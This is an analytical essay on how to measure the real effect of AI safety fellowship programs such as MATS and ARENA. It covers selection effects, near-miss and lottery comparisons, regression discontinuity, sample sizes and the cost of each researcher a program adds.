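Suppose an application score has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance among all applicants. Measure both in standard deviations, a standard measure of spread, so that each has a variance of 1. The score then explains 0.5² = 0.25 of the variance in performance, and other things explain the remaining 0.75. Now suppose the program admits only high scorers, whose scores have 40% of the applicants' spread. Among them:

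- the score contributes 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.04 to the variance in performance;
- the other influences still contribute 0.75, so the total is 0.79;
- the correlation is √(0.04 ÷ 0.79), or about 0.22.

The score is as informative about each applicant as before, but it explains only 5% of the variance among admitted people, compared with 25% among all applicants. An evaluator who looked only at the admitted people might call the score nearly useless.

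In summer 2026, a stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI gave applicants a five-hour research-engineering task. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between application scores and task results among the 87 people who completed it, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.26. These people had already passed several rounds of selection, which can narrow the range of scores and lower the observed correlation. If the spread of their scores was 40% of the spread among all applicants, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.22, which is inside the interval. The result is therefore compatible with both a useless score and a fairly good one.

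Range restriction on the coding test alone doesn't fully explain the coding results. The three correlations average about −0.09, with a rough 95% interval that reaches only 0.05. With 40% of the spread in test scores, a true correlation of about 0.13 would shrink to 0.05. But MATS chose people for several qualities at once, which can distort a correlation further or reverse it.

Suppose applicants get 0, 1 or 2 points for coding and the same for commitment to safety, with every combination equally common, so the two qualities are unrelated among applicants. A program that requires at least 3 points in total would admit only those with 2 and 2, 2 and 1, or 1 and 2. Among the people it admits, the correlation between coding and commitment is −0.5, because anyone who scored 1 on one quality must have scored 2 on the other.

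Something like this may have happened at MATS. Coding scores correlated negatively with mentors' ratings of mission alignment in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). Weaker coders may have been admitted because they cared more or knew more about AI safety, and those strengths may have raised their overall ratings. The evidence supports MATS in giving little weight to small differences in coding scores between otherwise strong applicants, but it doesn't show that people who can barely code would do equally well.

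Selection can have a large effect even if applications are a poor guide to how any one person will perform, including among those admitted. MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants. If its overall judgment of applicants had a correlation of only 0.3 with later performance, and both followed a normal distribution, the people it chose would average about 0.6 standard deviations above the typical applicant even without any training from the program. With a correlation of 0.5, the advantage would be about one standard deviation.

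### Interview scores at Yale

An effective altruism group at Yale, part of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, had a similar result with a much smaller program. It had advised other groups to be selective in admitting people to their introductory fellowships, which are discussion courses. The organizers then compared fellows' interview scores with their later involvement in the group. In four rounds with about 15 fellows each, the correlations were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The organizers tentatively withdrew their advice and planned to admit everyone above a basic standard.

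Readers objected that the data included only people the group had admitted. The organizers replied that in some rounds they had turned down few of the people they interviewed. In spring 2019 and spring 2020, for example, they interviewed 22 people each time. Admitting the top 15 of 22 would reduce a true correlation of 0.5 only to about 0.37, so range restriction is a weaker explanation for those rounds. But the groups were so small that the confidence intervals for both rounds include 0.37. The organizers could conclude that they had no evidence for a time-consuming process, but not that it didn't work. Their measure of involvement, which ranked becoming the group's president highest, also has little to do with research ability.

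Medical training programs have the same difficulty. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues compared application data with later assessments of doctors at five emergency medicine residencies and found little connection between selection factors and first-year performance. Residencies, too, can assess only the doctors they admit.

### Noise in judging junior researchers

Range restriction can hide how well reviewers judge applicants, but their judgments are also noisy. Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, argues that people new to the field take rejection too seriously. Applications contain little information, and reviewers spend little time on them. First-round reviewers for Berkeley's AI doctorate, for example, are expected to spend only about ten minutes on each one. In 2015, a workshop organizer told Chan that he was probably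 not good enough at math to contribute to AI safety.

Spending more time with candidates doesn't necessarily make them easy to judge. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, told Chan that she remained very uncertain about people even after extended work trials. Their performance seemed to depend heavily on things like whether they worked in the office and how much attention she had given them. She also wanted to know how fast someone would improve, which is harder to judge than their current ability.

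The closest thing to data in Chan's post comes from an anonymous senior researcher, who listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021, all already motivated by AI safety. The researcher guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, then rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking up what the person had done since. On a ten-point scale, the ratings changed by an average of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people who now seemed most promising had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

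An average change near zero means that the early impressions were neither too generous nor too harsh overall. To interpret the 1.37, one also needs to know how much the ratings differed between people. The researcher says only that most were between 5 and 8. If the ratings had the same standard deviation *s* at both times and a correlation *r* with each other, then:

1.37² = 2*s*² × (1 − *r*)

The figures fit a correlation anywhere from about 0.06 (if *s* = 1), which would make the first impressions almost worthless, to about 0.58 (if *s* = 1.5), which would be quite good for a single meeting. The researcher also reconstructed the early ratings from memory, and doesn't take the exercise too seriously for that reason. Knowing how people turned out may have pulled those ratings toward the later ones, making the first impressions look more accurate than they were.

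MATS's records of people who reapply also suggest that one rejection says little about how a later application will do. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 567 of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Streams ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants made up 86 of the 188 ranked people whose application history is known, and MATS had presumably rejected most of those 86 at least once.

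Among empirical applicants in mentor review, streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of the others. That gap is 11 percentage points, compared with 9 in the full pool, so the figures don't really support MATS's argument that returning applicants benefit mainly in the early stages and that mentors don't see them very differently. Returning applicants may have improved, learned how to apply, or been stronger than other rejected applicants to begin with. They had also stayed interested in alignment without a place at MATS, so many of them might have kept trying to enter the field if MATS had rejected them again.

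### Whether programs report their selection as their effect

If a program publishes only its alumni's success, that success may mostly reflect how well the program selects applicants. This is more plausible because 30% of surveyed MATS alumni said they would have attended without a stipend. The stipend was $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and people willing to give that up might well have found another way into the field.

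The 30% is not an estimate of how many people would have entered the field anyway. Of the same respondents, 78% were doing alignment work. If the 30% would all have entered without MATS and nobody else would have, the program's effect among respondents would be 78 − 30 = 48 percentage points. If half of the other 70% would also have entered, the effect would be 78 − 65 = 13 points. The willingness to work unpaid makes an effect of 78 points hard to believe, but the effect could still be large or small.

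One reply is that strong applicants can gain a lot even if they would have succeeded anyway. Kidd argues that people with a better option would presumably take it, so those who come to MATS probably expect to gain something. A small improvement for an exceptional researcher can also be worth more than a large one for an average researcher. Suppose MATS raises an exceptional fellow's chance of entering the field from 90% to 95%, and that they would do ten times as much useful research as a typical fellow. The expected gain is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 times a typical fellow's useful research, compared with 0.2 times for raising a typical fellow's chance from 40% to 60%.

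This reply holds only if a program can tell who is exceptional. MATS concluded from its own analysis that applications can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that fine distinctions within the top fifth are largely guesswork. Mentors may be able to do better at the end of the program. MATS reports that in winter 2023–24, mentors judged that 41% of the fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI safety team within a year, and that 16% could found a new AI safety organization. Enough time has passed for MATS to check those judgments against what each fellow went on to do.

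Another reply is that good selection itself helps employers. A small organization can't easily read 2,000 applications, but it can look at a list of MATS fellows. If that saves its researchers weeks of interviews or helps it avoid a bad hire, the field benefits even when the fellow would have found a similar job anyway. A comparison of fellows' careers with and without MATS would miss this benefit because it goes to employers.

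A program's vetting is probably worth more to employers at the end of the program than at the start. An offer from MATS shows that someone did well in a noisy application process, but by the end a mentor has seen 12 weeks of that person's work. However, employers who rely too much on a program's name may overlook people whom it rejected by mistake.

An evaluator could estimate the value of this screening by asking hiring managers how long they would have taken to find the same person without the program. The time saved would also have to justify the program's cost. If employers mainly valued the selection, MATS could provide much of that value without paying for three months of stipends and housing, for example by offering to introduce its 63 waitlisted applicants to employers.

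## Comparison groups that could separate training from selection

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programs, audited what 17 AI safety talent programs had published about their impact. The programs included MATS, ARENA, SPAR and Anthropic's fellowship. She found that none had published results for a comparison group, such as rejected applicants, matched controls or applicants who lost a lottery for places. Programs that discussed what would have happened without them relied on participants' guesses.

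| What the program had published | Programs (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort ran | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |
| A cost per outcome that includes all overheads | 1 |

Thomas-Walters used AI to find and extract the programs' claims, then checked every figure against the live page. Her check would catch false figures in the AI's output but not reports missing from it, and one missed report would be enough to make a count of zero wrong. However, Kidd and staff from another training program replied to the audit, and none of them pointed to a comparison she had overlooked.

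No program appears to have published an evaluation with a comparison group since the audit. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps and wasn't in the audit, released an impact assessment in response to it. ML4Good says it reported a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and tried to estimate how alumni who didn't reply were doing. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to add one for its next cohort.

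### Following near-miss applicants

The cheapest comparison would use near-miss applicants, the people whom a program rejected with scores just below its admission threshold. Programs already have these people's names, scores and application forms. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a cohort that finished long enough ago, and fix the outcome before looking at anyone's career. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary outcome.
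2. List the lowest-scoring people the program admitted and the highest-scoring people it rejected.
3. Use the application forms to check that both groups had similar experience when they applied.
4. Remove the program's name from everyone's public profile, then have someone who doesn't know who attended decide which people meet the definition.
5. Compare the two shares.

This design assumes that the two groups would have done equally well if the program had admitted neither. Its estimate applies to people near the threshold, so it provides little information about the program's strongest fellows.

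Comparing near-miss applicants with all fellows would give a larger sample, but some selection effect would remain because the top fellows were probably stronger from the start. The difference would still give a rough upper limit on the program's effect. If 75% of fellows and 65% of near-miss applicants worked in the field, the program probably raised its fellows' chances of doing so by no more than ten percentage points over their next-best route. This limit holds only if few of the near-miss applicants got into the same program later.

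Many rejected applicants find another way into the field, which evaluators call contamination. Suppose any fellowship raises a person's chance of entering the field by 20 points, and 40% of MATS's near-miss applicants join a different one. The near-miss group then gains 0.4 × 20 = 8 points on average, so the comparison shows an effect of 12 points instead of 20. The 12-point estimate is right for a funder deciding whether the field needs MATS, since the other fellowships would exist without it, but too low for someone who wants to know whether mentored training works at all.

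MATS encourages rejected applicants to reapply, and some of its near-miss applicants become fellows a year later. Dropping them from the comparison would remove some of the strongest people in the rejected group and make MATS look better than it is. The evaluator should instead keep everyone in the group that the first decision put them in, then divide the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in their attendance rates. If 95% of the admitted group attended and 25% of the near-miss group got in later, a 14-point difference in outcomes would imply an effect of 14 ÷ (0.95 − 0.25) = 20 points.

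### Regression discontinuity

Even close to the threshold, admitted applicants may be slightly stronger than rejected ones. Regression discontinuity deals with this by estimating how outcomes change with the score. The evaluator plots everyone's outcome against their score, fits one line to the rejected applicants and another to the admitted ones, and extends both lines to the threshold. The estimate is the gap between the lines at that point:

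effect at the threshold = (expected outcome just above it) − (expected outcome just below it)

In an invented example, 75% of admitted applicants and 40% of rejected ones enter the field, a gap of 35 points. Among rejected applicants, the share entering the field rises with their scores and reaches 52% at the admission threshold. Among admitted applicants, the share at the threshold is 64%. The program's effect on people at the threshold is therefore 12 points. The other 23 points are partly due to selection, though the program's effect may also differ for people with higher scores.

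The design assumes that, without the program, outcomes would have risen smoothly through the threshold. This fails if a reviewer who knows the threshold is 3.0 raises a favorite applicant from 2.9. An evaluator can check for such adjustments by looking for an unusual number of people just above the threshold or a sudden jump in their earlier qualifications. Noise in the scores makes the design more credible, because which side an applicant lands on then depends more on chance.

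A member of ML4Good's staff pointed out that some programs admit everyone who meets an absolute standard instead of filling a fixed number of places, so the threshold isn't arbitrary. Regression discontinuity can still work for these programs, as long as staff didn't set the standard with particular applicants in mind.

### Why MATS has no single threshold

In summer 2026, the central application score at MATS mostly decided which applicants mentors reviewed, and the mentors' rankings decided who got in. Passing the score cutoff therefore did little to improve the chance of admission for an applicant near it. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 118 applicants whom mentors reviewed because a language model recommended them, not because of their score. Streams ranked 13 of them (11%), and ranked applicants could still be waitlisted.

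If people just above the cutoff were ranked at a similar rate, passing it raised their chance of a ranking from about zero to about 11%. To estimate the program's effect, an evaluator would have to divide any jump in career outcomes by 0.11 or less. This would make the random error at least nine times larger, so the evaluator would need more than 80 times as many people to compensate.

The saved scores also don't match the decisions well. The 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced by the normal route averaged 0.06, while 892 people whom MATS had turned away averaged 1.78. The records may contain zeros for missing scores. Regression discontinuity requires the scores that staff used when deciding who advanced.

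The mentors' rankings are a better place to look for a threshold. Each stream's list has a line between the last person who got an offer and the next person, who didn't. An evaluator could number everyone by their distance from that line and combine the lists. But several things could go wrong:

- Someone who falls below the line in one stream may get an offer from another, so the rejected group should include only people whom no stream took.
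- A mentor may add a place because the next candidate is exceptional. The line then falls just below a very strong person, which makes the program's effect look too large.
- When people decline offers, places may go to others further down the list, so the evaluator needs the original order.

Most streams also take too few fellows to fit a line through their outcomes, so in practice the analysis would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place in the same stream. The 63 people on the summer 2026 waitlist would be a natural comparison group, since at least one mentor had wanted to work with each of them.

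### A lottery among similar applicants

A lottery would remove the need to assume that participants and the comparison group were alike. Staff would admit the applicants they were sure about, reject those who clearly fell short, and draw names for the remaining places. If 60 similar candidates were left for 30 places, the 30 drawn and the 30 not drawn would differ at the start only by chance, so there would be no selection effect to remove.

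The evaluator would still have to track both groups equally well. The estimate would apply only to people in the lottery, so a lottery for the last 30 places would leave out the strongest applicants. A lottery among all serious candidates would include them but would turn some of them away.

Animal Advocacy Careers, a small career-advice charity, has already done something similar. Its *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two preregistered randomized trials. In one, the charity offered an online course to 161 of 321 applicants. In the other, it offered a one-hour advice call to 68 of 134. In each trial, it sent the remaining applicants an apology and surveyed both groups six months after they had applied.

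Animal Advocacy Careers found tentative signs that both services helped, but more people in the control groups than in the treatment groups did not complete the surveys, so the remaining groups were no longer random. The research organization Rethink Priorities reanalyzed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant. The charity also compared people's jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, which avoids most of the dropout problem. Those results looked promising too, but many people would have needed longer to change jobs.

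In the discussion of the 17-program audit, one reader suggested giving applicants who lost an admission lottery a certificate saying that they had met the standard for admission. This would soften the disappointment. It could also make the study more informative, because if employers trusted the certificate, both groups would benefit from the program's vetting, and any remaining difference in their careers would come from the training, the contacts and the mentor's reference.

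### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator compares the share of people who enter the field in two groups of equal size. A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. With *C* as the share who enter the field without the program and *A* as the share who enter with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

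*n* = 7.85 × [*A*(1 − *A*) + *C*(1 − *C*)] ÷ (*A* − *C*)²

| Share without the program | Share with the program | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 70% | 90 |
| 50% | 80% | 36 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people. The summer 2026 waitlist of 63 people is too small to detect even a 20-point effect reliably. Two waitlists that size would be enough, but a 10-point effect would take about six, or two years of applications at three cohorts a year. A single ARENA round of 30 people could detect only a very large effect.

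A regression discontinuity requires more people than a comparison of simple averages because it estimates each group's outcome at the threshold, where the fitted line is least certain. If scores are evenly spread and the evaluator fits a straight line on each side, the estimate at the threshold has four times the variance of a simple average. The required sample on each side rises from 385 to about 1,540 for a ten-point effect, and from 90 to about 360 for a 20-point effect. Applicants far from the threshold add little, because a line that fits people near it may not fit them. If some people above the threshold don't attend, or some below it do, the required sample grows further.

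SPAR might be large enough to run a study alone. With more than 500 places planned for its latest round, it could in principle choose 385 fellows by lottery from 770 similar applicants. But its mentors also choose their own fellows, which would make such a large lottery hard to organize.

Most other programs would have to combine their data, as Thomas-Walters recommends. They would need to agree on one definition of success and measure it at the same interval after each admissions decision. They would also have to measure each applicant's distance from the threshold within that program and round, because a score of 3 at ARENA has no fixed equivalent at MATS. They would have to match names across programs, since an applicant who narrowly missed admission to one may be a fellow at another. The result would be an average across programs, which could hide the difference between a good program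 and a useless one.

Some outcomes would need fewer people. Since MATS mainly aims to speed people up, Thomas-Walters suggested measuring the time to a first role, which is easy to observe and could simplify a threshold study. People who never enter the field have no first role, so a better measure might be the months each person works in the field during the two years after the decision. If that number had a standard deviation of eight months, detecting a gain of four months would take about 63 people in each group, and detecting a gain of two months would take about 250.

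### Early-career grants in the Netherlands

Research funders have the same problem as MATS, because scientists who win grants tend to be those who would have done well anyway. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) uses a Dutch grant program for recent PhDs to separate the effect of a grant from the effect of selection. The program gave €250,000 grants to everyone above a strict threshold in its review scores and to nobody below it. The paper compares the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

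| Later outcome | Just below the threshold | Just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later funding than the narrow losers, not counting the original grant. But Bol and colleagues found no jump at the threshold in publications, citations or h-index.

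If alignment fellowships work the same way, near-miss applicants could end up with worse jobs than fellows but do equally good research. An evaluator who tracked only jobs would then overestimate how much the program had added to the field's output. Any comparison should therefore include publications, despite their limits as a measure.

Much of the gap in the Dutch results arose because losers were less likely to apply for the next grant. Some may have been discouraged by a rejection they would not have faced without the program. To that extent, the gap partly measures the harm of rejection, not just the benefit of the grant. Someone who narrowly misses a place at MATS could also give up on alignment research, which would make MATS's effect look larger than it is.

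The size of the Dutch effect may not be typical. Researchers later repeated the comparison in 14 grant programs run by six funders. They found that 20% of narrow winners and 18% of narrow losers won later funding, and that the difference again came mainly from who applied for it.

### A start-up accelerator in Chile

Start-Up Chile resembles a fellowship more closely. It brings in about 100 young companies at a time for six months and gives each office space and about $40,000. After two months, companies can compete for a place in a smaller program with monthly mentoring meetings, introductions and publicity. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) studied both stages with regression discontinuity.

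For the first stage, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee had 3,258 applicants, whom outside judges had ranked. The accelerator normally took the top 100, but it made exceptions and some companies declined, so ranking above the cutoff raised a company's chance of taking part by only about 17 percentage points. They found no evidence that the money and office space helped companies raise more funding, grow or survive. This is weaker evidence against an effect than one might expect from so many applicants, because estimating the effect of taking part means dividing the difference in outcomes at the cutoff by 0.17, which multiplies the random error by about six.

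The mentoring program had no official cutoff, but its staff usually rejected companies that scored below 3.6 in a pitching competition. Scoring above 3.6 raised a company's chance of admission by 52 percentage points. Among the 276 companies that competed, 59 of which got in, mentoring roughly doubled the average number of employees, from 0.9 to 1.8, and tripled the capital raised, from about $37,000 to $112,000.

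These results suggest that guidance and contacts can matter more than money, which is encouraging for programs built around mentors. But the accelerator also advertised the companies it chose, so the estimate combines the effects of mentoring and of being publicly selected. Companies just above the cutoff were also more likely to have raised money already, mostly from sources such as family and friends. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but it is still a reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

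The study also shows how hard it can be to trace rejected applicants. Start-Up Chile had kept no records of what happened to them. When the researchers surveyed all applicants, 9% replied, compared with 72% in a later survey of participants. The researchers relied mainly on LinkedIn, Facebook and a business database instead. Alignment programs that surveyed rejected applicants without paying them could expect similar difficulty.

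### A conference with a control group

The closest attempt in the effective altruism community concerned a conference. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), in *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees*, surveyed people before EAGxAustralia 2023, which they had helped organize, and again six months later. They gave the same questions to people who hadn't attended, most of them from a mailing list, and compared how much each group changed:

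estimated effect = (attendees' change) − (non-attendees' change)

This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the groups to start at different levels. It assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the conference. That assumption was doubtful here, because attendees began with far more friends in the community (12.9 versus 4.9) and applied for more jobs and grants. The researchers suspected that the attendees were younger and included more students. Students' plans might have changed more than those of older professionals even without the conference.

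Fodor and Tidmarsh found one significant difference between attendees and non-attendees across 20 numerical measures. Non-attendees' donations fell by A$1,263 while attendees' rose by A$43, which would imply that the conference raised donations by A$1,306 per attendee. They didn't believe this estimate because the survey asked about the previous six months, so someone who donated once a year could appear to have stopped. Removing three such donors reduced the difference to A$341, which was no longer significant.

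The lack of other differences isn't strong evidence that the conference did nothing. About 42% of each group dropped out, leaving 78 people. A reader who works in survey research calculated that a study of this size had a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on the survey's scales, and that about 200 people per group would be needed. The conference's supporters at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied that they care more about a few large career changes than about small changes in everyone's habits.

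The researchers proposed a lottery among about 60 borderline applicants to a future conference. With 30 people in each group, the lottery could reliably detect a rise from 50% to about 82%, but not a smaller one. The original study cost about A$10,000, including staff time, so a program that spends millions could afford a larger version, but it would have difficulty finding enough borderline applicants.

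### The dispute over randomizing

After the audit appeared, a reader with experience in global health urged MATS to run a lottery for one round. Kidd thought the results might be useful, but not useful enough to justify the lottery, and gave three reasons.

One reason MATS can't assign fellows at random is that its mentors choose them. Mentors are unpaid volunteers, and strong mentors are scarcer than strong fellows. The best mentors want to work only with the best applicants, so MATS would risk losing those mentors if it chose fellows at random.

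This rules out a lottery across the whole program but perhaps not a smaller one. A mentor with two acceptable candidates for the last place could let MATS choose between them at random, and a mentor with a clear favorite could opt out. If 45 streams took part in each of two rounds, MATS would have 90 people in each group, enough to detect a 20-point effect. The estimate would not cover the mentors who opted out, and their fellows may be the ones who gain the most.

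Kidd expects very advanced AI soon, so he also thinks that every cohort counts and that even slightly weaker fellows could do lasting harm by wasting top mentors' time. The loss from choosing fellows by lottery depends on how well mentors can tell candidates apart. Suppose mentors' ratings correlate at 0.3 with later performance, and a mentor rates two candidates for the last place 0.2 standard deviations apart. Choosing the lower-rated one would then lower expected performance by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations. The loss is small for a near-tie like this, but it could be much larger in a lottery among all of MATS's serious candidates.

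His remaining objection was that new organizations, senior jobs and important research typically appear 6 to 18 months after MATS, which he considered a long time to wait. The global health reader thought a study of career progress might even need three to five years.

Thomas-Walters replied that the urgency favors her proposal, which looks back at past applicants. It wouldn't change any cohort or require mentors to take fellows they don't want. Fellows from 2024 and earlier have already had more than 18 months, so MATS could have results as soon as someone traced them and the people it rejected. Kidd's objections justify caution about lotteries, but they don't explain why MATS hasn't followed up its near-miss applicants.

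The global health reader was less enthusiastic about a retrospective comparison because a program could analyze its own data privately and publish only a favorable result. Small choices about who counts as a near miss or what counts as a safety job could also change the result. Thomas-Walters recommended publishing the definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the data. An outside group that had committed to publishing the result would provide further protection.

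### The few fellows who matter most

A member of ML4Good's staff raised a more basic objection to studying the threshold. The staff member expects that, in a group of 15, the best three participants will often have more impact than the other 12 combined. ML4Good runs its program mainly for those three, who are rarely among the lowest-rated people it admits. Comparing the 15th and 16th candidates might therefore show no effect even if the program helped the top three a great deal.

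Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make more difference to those near the threshold. She added that a funder deciding whether a program should grow from 60 places to 70 needs an estimate for people at the threshold. That estimate is less useful for deciding whether the program should exist.

She is right about expansion, but her claim about the top applicants is a guess. A brilliant applicant might have found a job anyway but met a co-founder only because of the program. No threshold study can test this, because the program admitted everyone that strong. A lottery that included the strongest candidates could test it, but rare outcomes need large samples. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of people who start an organization would take about 430 people in each group.

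Some strong applicants win a place but can't attend, because of a visa problem or a family illness, for example. Their careers would be a better guide to what top fellows would have done without the program. Fodor and Tidmarsh tried to recruit people like this for their conference study but found too few. MATS has made hundreds of offers and could count how many went to such people. It would have to exclude those who declined for a better option.

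### Consent and unpublished evaluations

Applicants gave programs their information so staff could decide whom to admit, and studying their careers years later is a different purpose. Thomas-Walters says a program should either ask past applicants for new consent or document why its interest in the research justifies using the data without that consent. Analysts should see codes instead of names, and no published result should identify anyone.

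Asking for consent would bring back the problem of missing replies, and rejected applicants may be even less willing to help than alumni. The second option would avoid this problem where privacy law allows it. For future rounds, Thomas-Walters suggests adding a checkbox to the application form, which would let programs ask all applicants for consent before announcing decisions.

Published comparisons are lacking, but according to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact that it never released. Their existence is some reassurance that funders look beyond recruiting claims. However, outsiders can't tell whether any of them included rejected applicants, and a grantmaker can decide that MATS is a better use of money than its alternatives without estimating how many fellows would have entered the field anyway.

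Kidd argued that such internal reviews might be better than independent ones because few outside evaluators have the expertise to judge alignment research. He later clarified that he would prefer an independent review by a capable team. An outside evaluator could already check whether near-miss applicants have jobs at safety organizations, since that takes much less expertise than judging whether a paper matters.

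Funding may explain why so few programs have tried. Of the 17 programs Thomas-Walters audited, only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Kidd suspects it commissioned the assessment because its fundraising was going badly. Programs that can already raise tens of millions of dollars have less to gain from a study that might show a small effect.

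A large funder could change that by requiring its grantees to follow up with rejected applicants. It could also require them to use the common definitions needed for pooling. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering an internal project to set clearer standards for how its grantees monitor outcomes.

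## Whether a placement adds a researcher to the field, and at what cost

A placement adds a researcher to the field only if the participant would not have entered it anyway and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone about as good. Following applicants who were narrowly rejected can show whether the first condition holds, but not the second.

Both conditions fit into a formula for what a program spends on each researcher it adds:

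cost per added researcher = program cost ÷ (*P* × *a* × *b*)

*P* is the number of placements, *a* is the share of placed alumni who would not have arrived without the program, and *b* is the share of those people whom the employer could not have replaced with someone about as good. Anyone who divides a program's cost by its placements alone assumes that *a* and *b* are both 1.

Replacement is often partial. Suppose the employer would have hired a runner-up six months later, and the runner-up would have done 80% as much research each month. Over two years the alumnus does 24 months of work, while the runner-up would have done the equivalent of 18 × 0.8 = 14.4. The field gains 9.6 of the 24 months, so this person counts as 0.4 toward *b*.

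### ARENA 4.0 as an example

Thirty-three people finished ARENA 4.0, and on the last day four of them reported having confirmed jobs. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of £245,895 to ARENA in 2024 but doesn't say which rounds or costs it covered. One reader of ARENA's report on the round assumed the grant was the round's budget. When another reader asked about cost, ARENA replied that its marginal cost per participant was relatively low because it pays no stipends. It gave no figure, and marginal cost excludes most of the staff costs a funder pays.

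If the grant paid for that round and nothing else did, ARENA 4.0 cost about £7,500 per participant and £61,000 per reported job. Now assume that half of the four would have arrived anyway and that employers could have replaced half of the rest. That leaves 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 added researcher, for about £246,000. Both halves are assumptions, chosen for illustration, and the answer moves a lot with them:

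| Would not have arrived anyway (*a*) | *b* = 25% | *b* = 50% | *b* = 75% | *b* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | £984,000 | £492,000 | £328,000 | £246,000 |
| 50% | £492,000 | £246,000 | £164,000 | £123,000 |
| 75% | £328,000 | £164,000 | £109,000 | £82,000 |

The number of placements is just as uncertain. Another 24 participants were applying for jobs or planned to. If six of them later found one, *P* would be 10 and the cost calculated with the two halves would fall to about £98,000. But if the original four had their offers before the course, as most ARENA 5.0 participants with jobs did, *a* is close to zero for them, and any added researchers would have to come from later placements.

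Even £246,000 could be a good use of money. If the added researcher stayed in the field for five years, the training would have cost about £49,000 per year of research, on top of salary. The formula also leaves out people who would have entered the field later without ARENA, so a funder who cares about speed should count added researcher-months instead of added researchers.

### Many juniors and few supervisors

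Nobody has published an estimate of *b*, so the best available evidence is what employers say about hiring. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organizations, which included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, drawn from fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, and doesn't report how many people held each view.

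The interviewees described many talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. An organization with money for more staff may still be unable to take on juniors, because each supervisor can guide only a limited number. It therefore looks for people who can contribute immediately with little guidance. Employers put most weight on having worked with a candidate or on a reference from someone whose judgment they know.

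If the amount of supervision available limits the number of junior posts, an alumnus who needs supervision mostly takes a place that another junior would have filled, so *b* is low. An alumnus who can run a project alone doesn't use up one of those places, and the employer may have had no other suitable candidate, so *b* could be close to 1. A program can have alumni of both kinds, and a list of their jobs isn't enough to tell them apart.

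Supervision isn't the only limit on hiring. Teichman heard that a few large organizations had room for more people but couldn't get approval to hire them. Training more candidates for these organizations changes who they hire but not how many. Frontier AI companies also tend to use existing staff for the engineering jobs that put safety research into products, so fellowships are unlikely to increase the number of people doing that work.

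The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI systems take over more of it. They thought experienced engineers got much more out of these systems than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing. If they are right, the kind of placement that adds a researcher to the field today might only replace another researcher in 2028, unless the program also teaches people to choose good research questions and check the AI systems' work.

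Weronika Żurek (2026) reaches a similar view in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. In late April 2026, she gathered published posts and documents from roughly the past three years and talked to several people in the field. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, and thinks more programs would help mainly if they aimed at senior people or at particular gaps, such as AI security.

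That number is hard to reconcile with high placement rates at every program. If 80% of those fellows soon moved into the field, as MATS has claimed for its older alumni, the field would need 1,600 to 2,000 openings for them each year. Żurek suspects that the rate is lower at other fellowships, especially short or remote ones. Many fellows are also students, and some will appear in two programs' totals. She found no good estimate of the field's size more recent than 2023, so the number of graduates per vacancy is unknown.

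However, Żurek reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, although many also accept fewer than 3% of applicants. She bases this on her own research, which she had not yet published. If programs with thousands of applicants leave places empty, they must think that few applicants are good enough, and employers who want independent researchers may find even fewer. But selection is noisy, so some places may be empty because reviewers missed strong applicants.

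The two views are compatible, because a vacancy can attract 200 applicants and only one the employer would hire. *b* depends on how many applicants are above the employer's bar. Some field-building staff say that research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract zero to five qualified applicants out of hundreds. Żurek heard similar accounts about generalist jobs. If this is typical, *b* is probably well below one half for someone filling an ordinary junior research post and much higher for someone who can run operations or lead a team.

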